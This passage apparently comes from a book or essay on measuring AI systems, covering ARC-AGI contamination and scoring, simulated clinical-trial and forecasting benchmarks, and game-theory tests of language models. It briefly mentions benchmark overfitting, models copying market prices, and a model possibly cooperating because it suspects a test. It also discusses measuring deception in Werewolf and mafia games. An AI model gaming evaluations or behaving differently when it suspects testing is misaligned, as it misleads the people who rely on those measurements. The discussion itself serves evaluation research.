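*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems' scores on the first version of the ARC benchmark stayed below 20% until 2024. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on the second.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, found a clue in Gemini's reasoning that its training data included ARC-AGI material. The foundation gives models the grids as plain numbers, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. But while solving a task, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6, and a model could not infer them from the numbers alone.

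This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material. It is much weaker evidence of a problem with the scores, since hundreds of the tasks are public and meant for practice, and it doesn't suggest that anyone leaked the private ones. Chollet and colleagues suspect that developers could train for the private tasks indirectly because they were similar to the public ones. A developer could have a model invent tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private tasks would be close to something the model had practised.

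Chollet and colleagues believe that this kind of overfitting now affects the two tests, but they can't tell whether developers did it on purpose or measure how much it helps. The contest winners openly used the method. Vahdati and colleagues put the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 at 24% and report that it took hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples to get there. This makes the suspicion plausible, but it doesn't show what the large companies did. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't separate better reasoning from contamination in the rising scores of larger models. The drop from 93.0% to 68.8% between versions doesn't resolve this either, because the second version was designed to be harder.

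### ARC-AGI-3 and its defences

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, no rules and no stated goals. Each game, which the foundation calls an environment, uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves.

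In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to press keys, see what changes, guess the goal and plan how to achieve it. Earlier versions supplied all the evidence, whereas this one tests inference from experiments that the player chooses. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), divides this ability into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The score combines all four, so a low score doesn't show which one went wrong.

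The foundation checks novelty partly by measuring the length of computer programs. For example, one 200-line program might solve environment A and another might solve environment B. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, it is at least 50% shorter than the two programs combined, and the foundation treats the environments as too similar. This method measures similarity only between environments within the set. Designers also had to avoid resemblances to existing video games, which they judged for themselves.

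Another check is whether a game can be won by luck. Automated players press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and they must not win any level after the first. The foundation also maps the states a game can reach to estimate how often random play would win a level, and it sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on that rate. The limit is looser for first levels because they serve as tutorials. For example, random play wins the first level of an environment called ls20 once in 355 tries.

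Systematic search can still get through some levels of a game that passes these checks. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the top two entries scored 12.58% and 6.71% by exploring as much of each game as they could. The winner learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and the runner-up kept a map of the states it had seen. Neither needed much understanding of a game to complete some of its levels. This is the main reason for counting actions in the score.

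Of the 135 environments, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The foundation made the private ones harder and gave them mostly different mechanics so that practising on the public ones would help less. It excludes scores on the public set from its official leaderboard. It also tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test, although it can't see what a company trained its model on. A developer could still build thousands of similar games for training, as was also possible with the grids.

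### What "100% solvable" means

The launch announcement reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. AI scores have since risen steeply and depend heavily on the harness. The human figure also needs some explanation.

It comes from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026. The study covers 458 members of the public, tested in person in San Francisco, though the technical paper gives 486. Each person had one attempt at each game, with no practice and no mention of AI. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. Results varied widely between environments, as these eight of the 25 public ones show.

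| Environment | People who tried it | People who solved it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| su15 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Across all 25 environments, people made 342 attempts and succeeded in 145 of them (42%). In 15 environments, fewer than half of the players succeeded. These 25 are the easy environments, and the foundation has not published the same table for the private ones.

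"100% solvable" means that at least two people solved each environment. It does not mean that a typical person could solve all of them, or that any one person did. The figure largely reflects how the environments were selected, because the foundation tested 414 candidate environments on people and revised or dropped those that fewer than two could finish. If ten people try an environment that only one person in ten can solve, it will still pass about 26% of the time.

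The 42% could underestimate what people can do. Players had 20 minutes per environment before staff prompted them to stop, but the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, and the $5 bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. The figure could also be too high, because the foundation removed some failures by leaving out participants who made little effort and not counting sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts.

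ARC-AGI-2 has the same gap between panel and individual results. Vahdati and colleagues report that panels solved every task, while the average individual scored 60% and about a quarter of the people who tried each task failed it. Their comparison table still lists human performance as 100%. If two people out of 14 win a game, that is enough to show that it is fair and can be won without special training, but it is weak evidence that humans find it easy.

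### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an AI system takes to finish a level with a human baseline:

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the AI system's number of actions. A level that the system doesn't finish scores 0. Squaring punishes waste, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%. (The equation in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%.)

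At launch, h was the second-best human result on each level. In April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median among people who finished the level. If an agent finishes a level in 40 actions, the second-fastest person needed 20 and the median person needed 30, the change raises the agent's score from (20/40)² = 25% to (30/40)² = 56%. Because the ratio is squared, a percentage error in the baseline roughly doubles in the score, so a baseline that is 10% too high raises the score by 21%.

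ARC Prize changed the rule because bad luck could lower scores. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and an unlucky choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach. They then scored low if the baseline came from a very fast player. The foundation estimates that its April changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is small on a scale of 100 but about equal to the best frontier model's total score at launch, 0.50%.

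The new rule changes nothing when only two or three people complete a level, because the median player is then the second-best player. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two as the median. This applies to the final level in five of the 25 public environments, including sp80 and bp35, and final levels count most.

Within an environment, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An agent that scores 100%, 56% and 25% on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck has an environment score of (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.56 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or about 19%. An agent can't make up for missing levels by being very fast elsewhere, because its score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. Missing the last of five levels limits it to 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all environments.

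The same rule gives a fairer idea of how people do. Of the 12 people who tried the six levels of sp80, two finished, one completed five levels, two completed four, and the rest completed two or fewer. Even at the highest efficiency the rules reward, their average score could not have exceeded about 35%. That was still far above any frontier model at launch, but the gap was much smaller than the one between 100% and 0.26%.

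To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible, since a level finished any later would earn less than 4%. This is true for that level, but an agent stopped on level 2 of five also loses its chance at levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight.

The score also does not depend on how long an agent reasons, even if it takes hours between two key presses. The test therefore measures how little experience a system needs, regardless of how much computation it uses. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and it is a sensible measure when experience is expensive or dangerous. It is less helpful for comparing systems on cost, so the leaderboard plots the price of each run next to its score.

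### Simulated data with a known answer

When testers simulate data, they choose the true answer first. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) does this with clinical trials, which it places in the records of a fictional drug company. In the smaller tasks, an AI agent gets the records of one trial and estimates the drug's effect. In the larger ones, it manages a drug's development through several phases on a limited budget and timetable. The benchmark has nearly 3,500 tasks, and Clifton ran 24 models on it.

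Simulated drug trials let testers check a system's answer against the drug's exact effect, because the testers set that effect themselves. In real trials, nobody ever learns the exact effect.

Clifton scores each analysis by running the agent's code again on new simulated trials. The migraine trial from earlier shows why one trial isn't enough. With 353 people in each group and true rates of 30% and 40%, the standard error of the estimated difference is

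√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)/353) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. A sound analysis of a single trial will therefore often miss the true difference of 10 points by 3 or 4. A flawed analysis that is 3 points too high on average, perhaps because it drops patients who left early, can easily land on exactly 10. Over 1,000 new trials, the chance errors average out to about a tenth of a point and the flaw is obvious. Rerunning the code also makes a memorised answer useless.

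It also checks the agent's stated uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of repeated trials, which a tester can verify only by knowing the true effect and repeating the trial many times. The strongest agents' intervals contained the true effect 94–95% of the time. Their estimates came within 6% of a reference analysis that accounts for how the data arose, even when the data broke a standard assumption. The best model is now 3.5% behind that reference, down from 19% a year earlier, and misses badly on 1% of tasks, down from 15%.

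The agents are worse at making decisions. The strongest agents corrected for recording errors on 83% of the tasks where the errors were equal and no correction was needed. When managing whole drug programmes, the best agent achieved 48% of the value available to a decision-maker who knew the truth, while a simple rule-based developer achieved 58%. Clifton concludes that the strongest models analyse data competently but don't yet make reliable long-term decisions. The benchmark tests both statistical estimation and the choice of what evidence to pay for, and current systems are much better at estimation.

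A simulated trial contains only the kinds of problems its author thought to program. An agent that has learned the usual problems with trial data could score well and still miss something odd in a real hospital's records. The tasks are also public, so later models may train on them. Drawing new trials from the same simulator would not fully solve this problem, for the same reason new grids did not protect ARC-AGI-2.

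### Questions about events that have not happened yet

The answer to a question about the future cannot leak, because nobody knows it yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks AI systems for the probability of future events, then waits to see whether they happen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says this removes any risk of contamination. The test measures judgement under uncertainty, which involves finding relevant evidence, working out how often similar events happen, and estimating a sensible probability.

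ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. One question is very weak evidence of skill, since even a perfect forecaster's 80% predictions fail one time in five, so a meaningful result requires hundreds of questions. Systems are added to the main leaderboard only after 50 days. Some researchers avoid the wait by asking about past events and hiding later news from the system, but then the answer can leak to it again.

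There are two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms where people bet or vote on events, and forecasters see the current market price.

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, provide the human comparison. They were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, in the autumn of 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported its Brier score as 0.101. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which lists Cassi's system at the top. Tests of whether each system was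 as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

A high p-value means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is harder to do with fewer questions. The human data are a bigger weakness. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with today's systems. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

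Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives this more weight. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss and revise them. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Systems may also copy the market price they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

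The most serious objection to using market questions to measure inference is that forecasters can copy the market price. Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with that price. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse on market questions than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high rank on these questions is therefore poor evidence of independent judgement, because a forecaster could earn it by repeating the price. Dataset questions don't have this flaw, and 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard for those in July.

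A rival test avoids the old human baseline by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with a real lead of around 6 points for either side, but not with a 20-point gap. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

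Together with the ForecastBench results, this makes rough parity between AI and human forecasters on ordinary questions hard to deny, even if some of the scores on ForecastBench's market questions come from copying market forecasts. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He thinks the open problem is how far that success carries over to other kinds of questions.

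One of his examples is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic win at the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Waiting can't fully settle this question, because the Democrats will either win or lose, and nobody will see what the market would have done otherwise. Clifton's simulated trials can show both outcomes, but only for a world that someone has programmed.

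## Measuring strategic behaviour with games

Games are useful for testing strategic behaviour because their rules set the payoff for every combination of choices. A tester who knows how the opponent plays can work out the best choice and compare it with the model's, much as in a simulated trial.

### Games, strategies and best replies

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, what each can see before acting, and payoffs that depend on what everyone does. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the player might face. A best reply is a strategy that earns the most on average against the other players' strategies. If every player's strategy is a best reply to the others, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

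The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for them |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for them | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would score more if they both cooperated.

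Repeating the game can change the best reply. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that the opponent plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). A player who always cooperates earns 3 a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one. Cooperation is at least as good when

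3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. With a 90% chance of another round, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. At 75% they earn 12 and 8, and at 25% they earn 4 and 5.33. Cooperating for a while before defecting doesn't change the threshold, because the player faces the same choice at the start of every round.

The best reply can depend on the opponent. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the chance of another round is 60%, always cooperating against it earns 7.5 and always defecting earns 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.8. So to judge whether a model played well, a tester needs to know the opponent and the chance of another round as well as the model's cooperation rate. Some experiments leave that chance vague. *Tracking Representations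 in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tells the model only that there is a good chance of another round. That may be enough for studying how a model uses evidence, but it is too vague for calculating a best reply.

### The 2025 tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments with these payoffs. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. Every player met every other, for a total of 276 matches. Strategies that scored well per move then gained copies, low scorers lost them, and everyone played again, for five phases in all. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the others used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seventh dropped most of the fixed strategies and added Claude 3 Haiku.

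The models saw the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 past moves. The prompt told them to maximise their total score and to explain each move before making it. They made 31,949 moves. These are the results for the newer pair in three of the tournaments:

| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds per match | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final copies of Gemini and GPT (2 each at the start) |
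|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Just under 10 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 and 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 and 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 and 0 |

When matches were very short, Gemini switched to defecting and grew to more than two-thirds of the population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how each model responded to particular events, and they call this pattern of responses the model's strategic fingerprint. In the seventh tournament, after a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, Gemini cooperated again 9% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 63% for Claude.

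In the first six tournaments, the models ranked between fourth and ninth of 12 on score per move, so the paper is generous in describing them as highly competitive. In the 10% tournament with the newer pair of models, a simple program that guesses which of four strategies its opponent is using gained the most, growing from two copies to seven.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning and not merely recalling known strategies. They point out that no stored answer would fit, because matches ended at random, some opponents played partly at random, and others were language models. This rules out copying a known match move by move, but the models could still have recalled a general rule such as "defect when the future is short", which is a standard textbook rule. The prompt also used the textbook payoffs and included the chance of the match ending.

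They also argue that the models played differently despite presumably being trained on the same literature. But other differences in training can produce different habits, and GPT-4o mini's near-constant cooperation looks more like a habit than a calculation.

Their best evidence is in the explanations. In the tournament with very short matches, Gemini mentioned the likely length of the match in 98.6% of the explanations sampled. In one of them it wrongly put the expected length at four rounds instead of 1.3, and it cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. This suggests that the explanation influenced the move, since otherwise the error shouldn't have mattered, but a model already inclined to cooperate could have written a faulty justification afterwards. A tester could find out by changing the number in the explanation and letting the model finish, as in the earlier letters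 problem.

The tournaments show that Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the chance of the match ending, since a fall from 85% to 2% is far too large to be luck. The population counts are less reliable because each tournament ran only once. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* also noted that the models were small and sometimes old, and that stronger ones might play differently.

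### Later studies and the effect of wording

A model's strategic behaviour is a poor guide to its successor's, even when both come from the same company. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude became much less forgiving. After an opponent defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated at least 40% of the time in the 2025 tournament, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4.5% of the time in Affonso's games.

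Both studies tested GPT-4o mini, and its cooperation rate was at least 87% in one and 50.3% in the other. Affonso used different opponents, told the models how many rounds there would be, labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, and included other cooperation games. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so two laboratories could report accurate cooperation rates for the same model that differ by 37 percentage points.

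Models within Affonso's study are also hard to compare because they faced different opponents. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination, while the 16 mostly cheaper models also played each other. This explains some of the difference between the cooperation rates of Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%) and GPT-5 Nano (1.5%), but not much of it, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when the other player had just cooperated.

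In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then had the strategies compete in simulated populations. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that the results match the 2025 pattern, in which Google's models were aggressive and OpenAI's were cooperative. In the most striking results, aggressive strategies took over in 77% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they made up two-thirds of its starting population. Cooperative strategies took over in 70% of runs for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose starting population was evenly split between the three types. From an even start without random errors, Gemini's aggressive strategies took over in at most 24% of runs, fewer than the one-third expected by chance. This is weak support for the older pattern. Because the models wrote each type on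 request, the results also reflect how well they can write it more than which type they would choose.

The results of the same experiment depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In a population that began two-thirds aggressive, again without random errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 24% of runs when the prompt used the language of game theory, and in 65% when it presented the dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation.

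The language of the prompt also affects how models play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models which did well at the prisoner's dilemma in English tended to do badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa. If the prompt tells a model to maximise its score, neither the story nor the language changes the best reply, so a model that plays differently across versions makes an error in at least one of them. Without a stated goal, the difference is harder to judge, because people also behave differently in a negotiation than in an abstract puzzle.

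Testers can measure how much a model's cooperation rate depends on the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the character the model plays, the wording of the instructions and the format of the game's history, with 30 simulations for each condition. Testers who do this can report a range of cooperation rates, which is more honest than reporting only the rate from the first prompt they tried.

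### One-shot games and thinking ahead

One-shot games can test how many steps a player takes in reasoning about the others. In the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and one who expects them to pick 22 picks 15. Researchers call these players level 1, level 2 and level 3. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

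Yet 0 is usually a losing guess. People's first guesses average around 37, according to Affonso, and the best reply to that is about 25. The right answer depends on who else is playing, which a prompt may not specify. The prompt in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the model as one of 18 players but gives no information about the other 17. A guess of 0 may reflect an assumption that the opponents are perfectly rational, or it may repeat the textbook answer. Describing the other players, or giving their past guesses, would make the answer much easier to interpret.

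The 11–20 game is harder to answer from memory, at least in its altered forms. In the basic version, two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 20 extra points. The best reply to 20 is therefore 19, which earns 39 points. The best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), a study of human players, puts the numbers in a row of boxes and gives the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the other player's. In one version, the order is 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, then 20. The best reply to 20 is now 11, which earns 31 points, while 19 earns 19. If a model told to expect 20 still answers 19, it has probably recalled the original game.

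The basic game has no equilibrium in which each player settles on one number. In equilibrium, players randomise, choosing 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. One answer can't show whether a model does this, so a tester has to start a fresh game many times and look at the distribution of answers.

Affonso found that models differed much less on games of this kind than on cooperation, and suggested that they share a strategic competence learned from similar training text. The scores could also be similar because the training text of every model discussed the same famous games.

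### Games with new rules

The obvious remedy is to test models on games whose rules they have not seen. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner. The tester explains a game's rules in plain English only when play begins, and the model fails if it makes a single illegal move. In one of Gardner's games, a version of noughts and crosses, the first player to get three in a row loses, so the usual strategy backfires. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by not stating the rules at all, but its games are single-player.

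*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) describes several ways to make new games. Designers can start from nothing, which is slow, or they can combine known games or change their rules, goals or number of players. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent each game and write its code, and a separate program learned to play by competing against itself. Each tested model's score was how often it beat that program. In 2025, ordinary models such as GPT-4o won 7–9% of the time and reasoning models 31–36%.

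A new game has no experts and usually no published theory, so it is hard to judge how good a trained opponent is. An AI system that wins a third of its games could be playing decently against a strong opponent or poorly against a weak one. If the game is small enough, a computer can work out the best reply in every position, which solves this problem but limits the variety of games a test can use.

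Some supposedly new games are based on published rules. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) turned 360 rule descriptions from Wikipedia into playable games. This gives testers a large and varied supply, but the same descriptions are very likely in language models' training data.

Failing a model for one illegal move also makes the score depend heavily on rule-following. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition that drew 944 AI agents from 76 teams. In its final stage, 38.6% of games of Codenames, a word-association game, ended because of an illegal clue. Rule-following is worth testing, but counting illegal moves separately lets evaluators tell rule-breaking from poor strategy.

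New games also stop being new once developers train on them. The winning team in one of the competition's unrestricted divisions trained a small open model on the games, and the model beat GPT-5 running on prompts alone. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on three hidden-role games from the SocialGym benchmark and tests them on three others. Holding some games back is sensible, but the test games still have a lot in common with the training games, so success on them shows only that the skill carries over to similar games.

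### Public arenas

In an arena, models play each other many times and receive ratings. The tasks get harder as the opponents improve, so the best model has no maximum score to reach, as it does on a fixed benchmark. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena set up by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It offers chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, in which two hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by six other players.

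Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of poker. To reduce luck, the models played every sequence of poker deals twice, swapping seats and cards. These results are from models available in February 2026, with poker winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets:

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
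| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and was in the top tier at Werewolf, but it lost money at poker. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom in chess but did well at poker. These results show little sign of one general strategic ability that a single game could measure.

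Even within poker, the ranking depends on whether the tester counts money or matches won. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most money overall but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third on winnings because its wins were large.

Chess is the clearest example of a game covered in models' training data. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that every model tended to play the Sicilian Defence, so they ran a second contest that started from 20 other common openings. The rankings were similar, which suggests that they didn't depend on one memorised opening. But all 20 openings are popular and widely written about, so this is a fairly weak test of whether the rankings depend on memorisation.

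Other players' mistakes can also distort the results. In Secret Mafia, the *MINDGAMES* competition's version of Werewolf, 50.3% of final-stage games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move. *MINDGAMES* concludes that an agent could climb the rankings by surviving while others made errors. The competition's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma had no errors, probably because the software replaced invalid moves with a default. The prisoner's dilemma ranking is therefore much easier to trust, even though both games used the same rating system.

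*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses an elimination game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each round, models playing under anonymous names talk in private pairs, make speeches and vote one player out. The game starts with seven models. After five rounds two remain, and the five who were voted out choose the winner, so a model has to get rid of rivals without turning them against it.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and estimated each model's skill, λ. A model's chance of winning is its λ divided by the sum of λ for all seven players. GPT-5.5 had the highest average estimate, 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86. Against six models with a λ of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 48% of games (5.64/11.64), compared with 14% if all seven players were equally skilled.

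### Ratings, rivals and circular results

Many arenas use the Elo system from chess or a close relative of it. If A has the rating R₁ and B has R₂, A's expected score against B is

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%. Each player gets a single number, which works well if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones.

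*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) points out that ratings on a single scale can't represent circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these wins happens 70% of the time, all three players win half their games overall and get equal ratings, which wrongly predict a 50% chance of winning in every pairing.

The choice of opponents can then determine the ranking. If a company enters two more copies of B, and every player meets every other equally often, A wins 60% of its games, each B wins 50% and C wins 40%. A comes first and C last, although no player's skill has changed and C still beats A 70% of the time.

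Loops can also appear by chance. If three equally good players each play each other once, with no draws, two of the eight possible sets of results are loops (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse). This gives a 25% chance of a loop that doesn't reflect any difference in skill. A tester needs many games for each pair before treating a loop as real, and should publish the results for every pair alongside the ratings.

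Murphy's game has a version of this problem. When the two finalists came from different companies, jurors from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for that finalist than other jurors were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic difference could have been chance. The finalists were anonymous, so jurors may have been responding to a familiar style.

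Jurors that favour finalists from their own company could affect who wins. Suppose two of the five jurors are OpenAI models, and each votes for an OpenAI finalist with a probability of 65.7% instead of 50%. If the final is otherwise even and the jurors vote independently, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. Murphy acknowledges that the rating model ignores such effects. GPT-5.5's lead is large, but its estimated skill partly reflects how many OpenAI models were in the pool.

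*SocialGym* (2026) reduces this dependence by having every model play every role and, in its two-player and two-team games, having each pair meet equally often. This makes comparisons within one pool fairer, but the ratings can still change when new models join. Testing against a fixed set of opponents makes results from different months comparable. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) does this, and warns that first place doesn't establish that an agent plays optimally or has beaten the leading human directly. Its agents also received feedback from matches against the same opponents while they were improving, so their ratings don't show how well they would play against opponents they hadn't faced.

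### Capability and propensity in games

Winning as a werewolf, like bluffing at cards, is weak evidence of how often a model deceives people outside the game. *Game Arena* tells its Werewolf players to put their team's victory above their own survival, and its poker players to maximise their expected winnings. These instructions suit a test of capability, because without them a model that plays cautiously to protect its money would look weak. But they also remove most of the choice that a test of propensity is meant to measure.

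Losses are also hard to interpret. Several teams in the *MINDGAMES* competition reported that their models tended to avoid lying outright when playing the mafia, so a low score in that role could mean that a model can't deceive well or that it tends not to.

The last round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known length comes closer to measuring a propensity. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a player who cares only about points should defect. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the start. Affonso told the models there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments.

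Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not have applied the reasoning about the final round. A tester could separate these explanations by asking a fresh copy of the model which move earns the most points in round ten. If it answers "defect" but still cooperates when it plays, it probably doesn't lack understanding, and a preference for cooperation is more plausible, though the model might also cooperate because it suspects a test.

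Whether a model played well depends on the goal it was given. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time in matches that would probably end after one round. This was poor play because Payne and Alloui-Cros had told it to maximise its score. If the prompt had not stated a goal, the same moves could have been a deliberate choice to be fair.

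## Fixing the conditions under which the system is tested

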